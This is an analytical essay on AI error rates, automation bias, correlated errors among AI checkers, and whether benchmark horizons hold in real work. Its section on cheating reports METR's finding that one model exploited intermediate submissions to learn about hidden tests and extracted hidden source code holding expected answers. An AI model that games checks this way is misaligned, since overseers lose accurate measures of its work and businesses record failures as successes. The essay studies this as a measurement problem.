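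Reasoning may weaken the link further. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads an AI's internal activity before it starts to answer, to predict how often the AI would solve each of some 4,000 competition maths problems. The problems' difficulty for students was known from past results. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the difficulty predicted by the probe correlated with difficulty for students at about 0.65 when the AI reasoned briefly and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length.

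Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this as a growing difference between what humans find hard and what the model finds hard. Some of the fall may be noise, because the probe also became worse at predicting the model's own success (its correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40). The model still wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found harder, including those it solved reliably. The length of its reasoning followed human difficulty more closely than its failures did. If other AI systems behave this way, degraded-human models will become less useful for predicting the remaining failures as those failures become rare.

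### Easy tasks that models fail

Despite the high correlations that Zhou and colleagues found, no model family had a range of difficulty low enough to make errors improbable. The main exception was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of even the easiest questions right. Models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed the sum with a plus sign.

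When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, the reviewers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and reviewers missed few errors.

The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, so its error rates are out of date. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

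Google DeepMind's *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) is stronger evidence because it includes reasoning models and deliberately varies the difficulty. It alters well-known logic and maths puzzles so that the answer becomes trivial, for instance by letting the boat in a river-crossing puzzle carry everyone at once. Models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. If model error rates were just human error rates multiplied by a constant, models would have done better on the easier versions. People who know a riddle by heart can make the same mistake, though, so the comparison depends on how often they do.

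This work dates from July 2025, and today's models may well do better on the same puzzles. Kang and colleagues' more recent results are encouraging. Of 518 image questions that people answered correctly when they had time, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven stronger models. Few questions seem to be easy for people but hard for almost every good model. Individual models still missed some of the 518, but their errors were spread over many questions.

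For high reliability, even scattered failures matter a great deal. Suppose an agent fails a fixed share *f* of tasks regardless of difficulty, and otherwise follows METR's curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-f)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

If *f*, the fixed share of tasks the agent fails regardless of length, is 1%, the agent never reaches 99% success on tasks of any length, however long its 50% horizon becomes. If *f* is 0.5%, the 99% horizon shrinks from about 1/207 of the 50% horizon to about 1/460, given a slope that makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. Forecasts that extend a curve from 50% to 99% leave out *f*. People also have a fixed share of failures, since they fail 0.5–1% of trivial tasks. A forecaster needs to know whether the AI's share is larger and whether it falls as horizons grow, but success rates on hard tasks provide almost no information about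 either.

### How people judge an AI from a few answers

Most users never see error-consistency figures. They judge an AI by its answers to a few questions, much as they would judge a new colleague. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call it "human projection" when this leads people to assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI.

When a person fails an easy task, that is stronger evidence of incompetence than failing a hard one. Suppose a competent worker fails 1% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while an incompetent worker fails 20% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. An employer who starts with even odds should put the probability that the worker is incompetent at 95% after one failure on an easy task, but at 73% after one failure on a hard task. If an AI's failures are unrelated to how hard people find the tasks, its failure on an easy task is no more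 informative than its failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, and it failed about a fifth of both the easy and the hard ones.

They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers, and 222 others for predictions about a randomly chosen person. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, which was almost exactly correct. But they were wrong about where it would fail, expecting it to be right about 90% of the time on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For each ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, expected accuracy fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person.

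Seeing one answer then shifted their expectations in the direction that projection predicts. A success on a hard problem raised confidence in ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. The difference after failures was modest, at about 0.8 points for every ten points of difficulty.

Whether such beliefs do harm depends on the decision. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded.

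| Type of problem | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants still chose it for everything after 60 decisions with feedback. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best division of work was 73% rather than 55%. The researchers chose the success rates to make overuse likely, so the experiment shows that the mistake can persist despite feedback but doesn't measure how common it is in offices.

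Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit over a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, logic and moral reasoning. People's estimates didn't change for most random pairs of questions, so the survey increasingly used pairs that seemed likely to change them.

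Vafa and colleagues used a small language model trained on these judgments to predict what people would expect of eight models, then compared those expectations with the models' real answers. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever its chance of being right seemed above 50%, but they fitted GPT-4 worst for a user who demanded 99%. They concluded that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences.

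The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score at that threshold mostly reflects how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, however few there were, so making fewer mistakes barely raised GPT-4's score. More strikingly, the scores imply that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to get wrong.

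Vafa and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a better model leads to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem reasonably assumes that it can do single-variable calculus too. If the user then gives it equal amounts of all three, a third of the answers are wrong. An employer can avoid this by testing an agent on the easy parts of a job as well as the hard ones, even though testing the easy parts would seem unnecessary with a human applicant.

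Projection can also make people give up on a system too early. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. The answers were all equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. For example, when a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more human mistake than a discussion of baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the stranger mistakes. Given a choice between links to Dewey and to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more human ones. Other parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

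## When is error-prone work worth using?

A system that makes mistakes, as Dewey did, can still be worth using if its good answers save enough and its bad ones do little harm. The harm depends largely on whether someone notices the bad answers in time.

### The usefulness threshold

Suppose a business can give a job to a person at a full cost of *H*, which includes the losses from that person's own mistakes. An AI attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, the checker catches a share *d* of the failures, and a person redoes those jobs for *H*. Each failure that the checker misses costs *L*. Using the AI is cheaper if

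$$a + v + (1-p)\,[\,dH + (1-d)L\,] < H$$

The business pays *a* and *v* on every job, and the amount in square brackets only when the AI fails. Solving for *p* gives the usefulness threshold:

$$p > 1 - \frac{H - a - v}{dH + (1-d)L}$$

With *H* at $120, *a* at $2, *v* at $20 and *L* at $1,000, the top of the fraction is $98. If the checker catches 90% of failures, the average failure costs $208, so the AI must succeed about 53% of the time to be worth using. If the checker catches only half, the average failure costs $560 and the threshold rises to 82.5%.

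Two agents that both succeed on 80% of jobs can therefore differ in value. If a checker catches 90% of the first agent's failures, using it costs about $64 per job. If the second agent's failures are harder to spot and the checker catches only half of them, using it costs $134, more than paying a person.

Human error rates enter the formula through *H*. The $120 might be $70 in pay plus an expected $50 from a 5% chance of a $1,000 mistake. If mistakes become more expensive, so does human work, and the threshold rises less than it would if *H* stayed fixed.

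| Loss from an uncaught failure | Full cost of human work | Threshold with no checking | Threshold if the checker catches half | Threshold if the checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $75 | 27.0% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| $1,000 | $120 | 88.2% | 82.5% | 52.9% |
| $10,000 | $570 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 63.8% |
| $100,000 | $5,070 | 94.9% | 90.4% | 65.3% |

Without checking, the threshold approaches 95%, the person's success rate. Matching the human error rate is therefore the right target when nobody checks the AI's work and mistakes cost far more than labour. With a good checker, the AI can fail about seven times as often as the person and still be worth using. But this comparison favours the AI, because nobody checks the person's work. If the same checker also reviewed human work, the last threshold in the table would rise from 65% to 94%.

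Checking also stops paying for itself once failures are rare enough. In the $1,000 example, a checker who catches 90% of failures saves more than $20 per job only while the AI fails more than 2.5% of the time. Checkers sometimes reject good work, which the formula doesn't include. If they rejected 10% of good work, the 53% threshold would rise to 56%.

The date when AI becomes useful for a job depends on how well someone can check the results, as well as on how fast the AI improves. If hazard is constant and horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent reaches 53% success on a given job about six months before it reaches 82.5%, and nearly two years before it reaches 99%.

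### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation using professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a professional's work took 404 minutes and cost $361 on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

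In the simplest scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task if it isn't good enough. If the model takes time *M*, review takes *R* and graders prefer the model's work a share *w* of the time, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here the reviewer catches every failure, so in the usefulness formula *d* is 1 and *L* disappears. *M* is only a few minutes, so the model saves time if *w* is above about *R*/*H*, which is 27%. It saves money if *w* is above about 24%.

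| Model | Share of tasks on which graders preferred its work | Speed compared with an unaided expert, one try | Speed, retrying until the work is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as an expert, but review and rework reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. Even if the model never failed, an expert who reviewed all its work would be only about 3.6 times as fast as without it.

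Retrying doesn't change the threshold, but it increases the gains above it and the losses below it. The figures for retrying are probably too favourable, because they are calculated as if every attempt had the model's average chance of success, whereas METR's repeated runs at a task usually had the same result. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their estimate underrates the models, because professionals would improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

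They also use a strict standard for success. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If professionals redid only the work rated that poorly, they would keep at least 82% of GPT-5's attempts and work about 2.2 times as fast as without it.

The assumption that reviewers catch everything matters more. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing work, or up to 1.8% of everything it produced, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Trying GPT-5 once saved about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophe in ten, that saving would be wiped out once the average catastrophe cost more than about $30,000. If they missed half, the threshold would be about $6,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis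 omits these costs. It also omits failures in the professionals' own work and the cost of reviewing it, which biases the comparison against AI.

### How long a task can be and still be worth delegating

The same reasoning can be used to work out how far beyond its 50% horizon an agent is worth using. Suppose a professional costs $150 an hour and an agent takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, for every hour the task would take a person. The agent then costs $17.60 per hour of human work, or about 12% of the professional's pay. If checking an attempt takes 20% as long as a person would need to do the task, the agent must succeed about 32% of the time to break even. This threshold is the same whether the business retries after a failure or gives the task to a person, provided that the checker catches every failure and, for retries, that earlier failures don't change the chance of success.

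The success curve then determines the longest task worth delegating. The table uses a 27-hour horizon and compares Ord's constant hazard with a falling one (a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6).

| Checking time as a share of task length | Required success rate | Longest worthwhile task, constant hazard | Longest worthwhile task, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a perfect automatic test) | 12% | 83 hours | 177 hours |
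| 10% | 22% | 59 hours | 101 hours |
| 20% | 32% | 45 hours | 63 hours |
| 30% | 42% | 34 hours | 40 hours |

The shape of the curve matters a great deal when checking takes almost no time, and very little when it takes 30% as long as doing the task. Cheaper AI also helps less than it seems to. If checking takes 20% as long as the task, even an agent that cost nothing would need to succeed 20% of the time to be worth using. If the curve flattens because some tasks are much harder than others, the business should hand a task to a person after the first failure.

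Software is a natural early use for agents because tests can check code automatically, but the tests miss many problems. Reviewers for METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 code changes written by an agent and found none ready to merge. Even the changes that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average. A business that relied on tests alone would therefore have a lower *d* than it thought.

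### Errors that people and AI share

The catch rate also depends on whether the checker tends to miss the same things as the AI. If a person misses a share $q_1$ of errors and an AI misses a share $q_2$, the share that both miss is

$$q_1 q_2 + \phi\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

Here φ is the error correlation, which is 0 if the two fail independently. It equals Geirhos and colleagues' kappa when both fail equally often.

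If a person misses 5% of items and an AI misses 10%, both miss the same 0.5% of items when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 2.5%, five times as many. The person then misses about 25% of the items the AI misses, instead of 5%. If those figures apply to checking the AI's work in the $1,000 example, the catch rate falls from 95% to 75% and the usefulness threshold rises from 40% to 71%.

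A correlation of 0.3 between people and a model is realistic. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images that might appear as legal evidence. Each model's correlation with people was 0.26 to 0.34, while the models correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used questions about AI safety and found correlations of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

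In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the correlation between model and expert errors was almost zero. A pair of specially trained models and a majority vote of 48 experts judged 89 management research proposals. The models and the vote were both wrong on 20 proposals, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent. But the experts' vote was wrong more often than right, and the models were wrong on 37% of the proposals. Some of those errors were probably close to guesses, which would be independent even if the models and experts had no complementary skill.

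The fact that people and a model make different errors is also of little use unless someone can tell which is right when they disagree. On the AI safety questions, groups of people were right 62.5% of the time and the Sonnet model 65.3%. Always picking the right answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78%, but in practice, methods for choosing between them did little better than the stronger one alone.

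Telling a model to think differently from people doesn't reliably help either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on forecasting tasks, for example by asking models to argue against human reasoning or rely on different information. The models' errors became negatively correlated with human errors in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

### The case for AI as a second checker

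An AI that is too unreliable to do a job may still be good enough to check a person's work. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in response to a benchmark that classed models as unsafe because they identified less than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that an accident requires both the person and the AI to miss the hazard, and that an AI doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar risks.

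In Radpour's example, a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6%. Under the same assumption, a tired person who catches 50% and the AI together miss 15%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the first pair would miss 11.5%, which is still a large improvement on the 20% the person would miss alone.

An AI checker can also save money even if it makes mistakes. Suppose a person makes an uncaught $1,000 mistake on 5% of jobs, and an AI checker misses 10% of mistakes on average. The expected loss falls from $50 per job to $5 if the person's and the AI's errors are independent, or to about $25 if their correlation is 0.3, before counting the cost of repairs. A $2 check would be worth buying in either case unless dealing with false alarms used up the savings. People may also start ignoring a checker whose alarms are usually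 false, so false alarms can matter more than Radpour suggests in regarding them as mere friction.

Radpour's argument also depends on people doing their own check properly. If they rely on the AI instead, they will make its mistakes too. Radpour calls this the most dangerous situation, and there is good evidence that it happens.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

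| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the $1,000 example, a checker who catches 19.8% of failures lowers the threshold from 88.2% with no checking to 88.1%, so the business would pay $20 per job for a review that barely makes the AI more useful. A checker as good as the very experienced radiologists would lower the threshold only to about 84%.

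These figures may not apply in hospitals. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate, and radiologists might learn to distrust a product that was wrong so often. They would have less reason to stay alert with a product that was rarely wrong.

Other studies found the same bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify. According to the paper, showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Reviewers may therefore be least dependable on difficult work, where the AI is also more likely to fail.

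*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that the bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the AI didn't raise the issue. The second error matters for Radpour's proposal because a laboratory worker with an AI checker may assume the work is safe if the checker doesn't flag a problem.

People can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. A sensible precaution is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This keeps the two sets of errors more independent, but it uses up much of the time AI would save.

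### Errors that AI models share

Using a second AI as the checker avoids human fatigue and costs much less, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

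Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. But random choice is too low a baseline for judging shared errors, because exam writers include wrong answers that look plausible. People who answer incorrectly also tend to choose those answers, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often they do.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, a version of kappa that treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

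Shared errors make AI judges too lenient towards models that resemble them. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. The preference for similar models persisted after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given too.

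Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

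Kohli also estimated that human panels are about twice as independent, but the comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct. Many of the sentences are also ambiguous, which makes some of the models' "errors" debatable.

Voting across models worked much better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B produce 12 answers to each of 30 competition problems. The most common answer was right on 11 problems. Liu then had models from four different families solve the same problems and used their consensus to choose among the 12 answers. This choice was right on 17 problems, the maximum possible, because only 17 had a correct answer among the 12. When a single model graded the answers instead, it chose correctly on only nine.

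The difference is the number of possible wrong answers. A maths problem has endless wrong answers, so even models that fail on the same problem rarely give the same one. Kohli's judges had at most three options, so wrong votes easily formed a majority. In Liu's tests, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Voting can't detect these errors. A business deciding whether to trust a vote should therefore find out how often its models give the same wrong answer, which a simple correlation between their failures doesn't measure.

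A weak AI check can be worthwhile once the AI doing the work is fairly reliable. If two models each fail 10% of the time with an error correlation of 0.6, the second succeeds on 36% of the jobs that the first fails. Suppose it catches that share of failures for $2, while a person catches 90% for $20. In the $1,000 example, the person is the better choice until the first model succeeds about 96% of the time. Above that rate, failures are too rare for the person's additional catches to justify the extra $18.

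### A million steps without an error

Voting has succeeded on a task of more than a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that made one error in 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

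Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to fresh copies of the model. Each copy received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step. The vote supplied the correct intermediate result, which Zhao had to provide in the arithmetic experiment.

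If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With one error in 1,000 answers, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Even with one error in ten, a lead of eight votes would give about 98%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step. The actual run finished without an error.

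Voting requires errors that differ between attempts, and Meyerson and colleagues took steps to get them. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. At an error rate of one in 1,000, this rules out a high correlation between the runs' errors, but a correlation of about 0.3 remains possible. In the full run, some moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

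The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that either problem suggested the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It mainly helped by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

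Few jobs suit this method as well as this one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step was small and of the same kind, and the system could compare answers exactly. They accept that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle in a few lines, since their aim was to test reliability over many steps. In most professional work, someone has to discover the steps first, and two good answers may look quite different. Voting also takes many more attempts when the steps are larger, because the chance that two attempts match exactly falls with every decision in a step.

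The method also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If the model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead cuts its chance of getting that step right to 23%, and requiring an eight-vote lead cuts it to 4%. One such step among a million would probably ruin the run, and requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely.

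## Do measured failure rates hold in real work?

A program could check every move exactly in the Towers of Hanoi run, which is rarely possible in paid work. Yet forecasts from both families of models rely on test results, most often METR's. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). At the current pace, if agents' horizons in real work are a tenth of their horizons on tests, every forecast date moves a year later.

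### Judgment without fast feedback

The public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested did far better at coding and optimisation than at designing new AI evaluations. One likely reason is that a model can quickly check whether code runs or a program has become faster, but has no such quick test for the design of an evaluation.

According to Newsroom America, METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year ago. A design can apparently reach METR's bar and still not be one its staff would want to use. Two ratings a year apart are also too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

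Training may widen the gap between the two kinds of work. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best when a program can check them, so models get the most practice at the work that is easiest to test. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Extending METR's trend to all office work assumes that skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest, as it might in a bright junior employee. METR's results so far suggest that it carries over only partly.

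### Successes that come from cheating

Some measured successes are also false. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

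Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks of a certain length and gets a quarter of those passes by cheating. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers its success rate to 45%. If success falls with task length at a rate that makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, this correction halves the measured horizon.

Cheating matters more at work than on a test, because METR's staff look for it and a busy manager may not. When an agent games an automatic check, the business records a failure as a success, which lowers the catch rate *d* in the usefulness formula. It is unclear how often this happens in offices. METR believes its test prompts can affect the rate, so its figures may not apply to other settings.

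### What OpenAI measured among its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, provides some of the best evidence on real assignments. It estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which are enough to calculate a rough horizon.

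The calculation treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, then draws METR's logistic curve through the two points. In October, the log-odds of success were

$$\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} \approx -0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx -0.62$$

Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.46. The curve gives a 50% chance of success (log-odds of zero) for tasks of 2.2 hours and an 80% chance (log-odds of 1.39) for tasks of about 16 minutes.

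| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those measured. If agents had completed 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes.

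The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would exaggerate the models' improvement. They may also have started delegating harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of it.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. On the October curve, a gap that large corresponds to a 40-fold difference in task length. Task length may explain some of the gap, since checking a training run could be quick. If it doesn't explain most of the gap, a manager at OpenAI could predict an agent's success better from the type of task than from its length.

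Researchers kept using the agents despite these failure rates. The median researcher's usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees also complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents save money, especially since OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. But it fits the prediction that agents can be useful at success rates near 50% when the experts assigning the work can recognise bad results.

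### Naam's comparison with the benchmark forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with two forecasts. One converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general measure of AI capability, into a horizon on METR's scale. The other is the original *AI 2027* scenario.

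| Benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI conversion, for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The horizon calculated from OpenAI's published success rates was similar, at 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI looks reasonable.

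The benchmark side of the comparison is less convincing, because METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which is a generous extrapolation. In November, METR's *50%* horizon for the best public models was 27 hours. If their 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or about 5.4 hours, it is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with 133 times in Naam's largest ratio.

The two kinds of horizon are also probably based on different people's task times. METR times outside contractors, while OpenAI's hours presumably describe researchers who know the company's systems. On one set of problems, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applies here, METR's 5.4-hour horizon would be 18 to 65 minutes for an insider, which is only about 1.5 to 5 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

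At 50% success, the gap may disappear. METR's 27 hours would be 1.5 to 5.5 hours for an insider, and OpenAI's 2.2 hours falls within that range. The ratio of 5 to 18 comes from too few problems to be conclusive, but it is large enough that a gap of 33 or 41 isn't good evidence of unexpected failure at work.

Impossible tasks could explain part of what remains at 80%. Test designers try to remove broken tasks, but a researcher may ask for something nobody could do with the available data. Suppose a fifth of the tasks delegated at OpenAI were impossible. Agents could then succeed on at most 80% of all tasks, and the 80% horizon would be zero. On the possible tasks alone, the October results would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the objections that ECI may be a poor measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of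 the other two companies.

The figures Anthropic has published don't settle the last objection. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, while OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish unaided. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam reasonably criticises the company for this.

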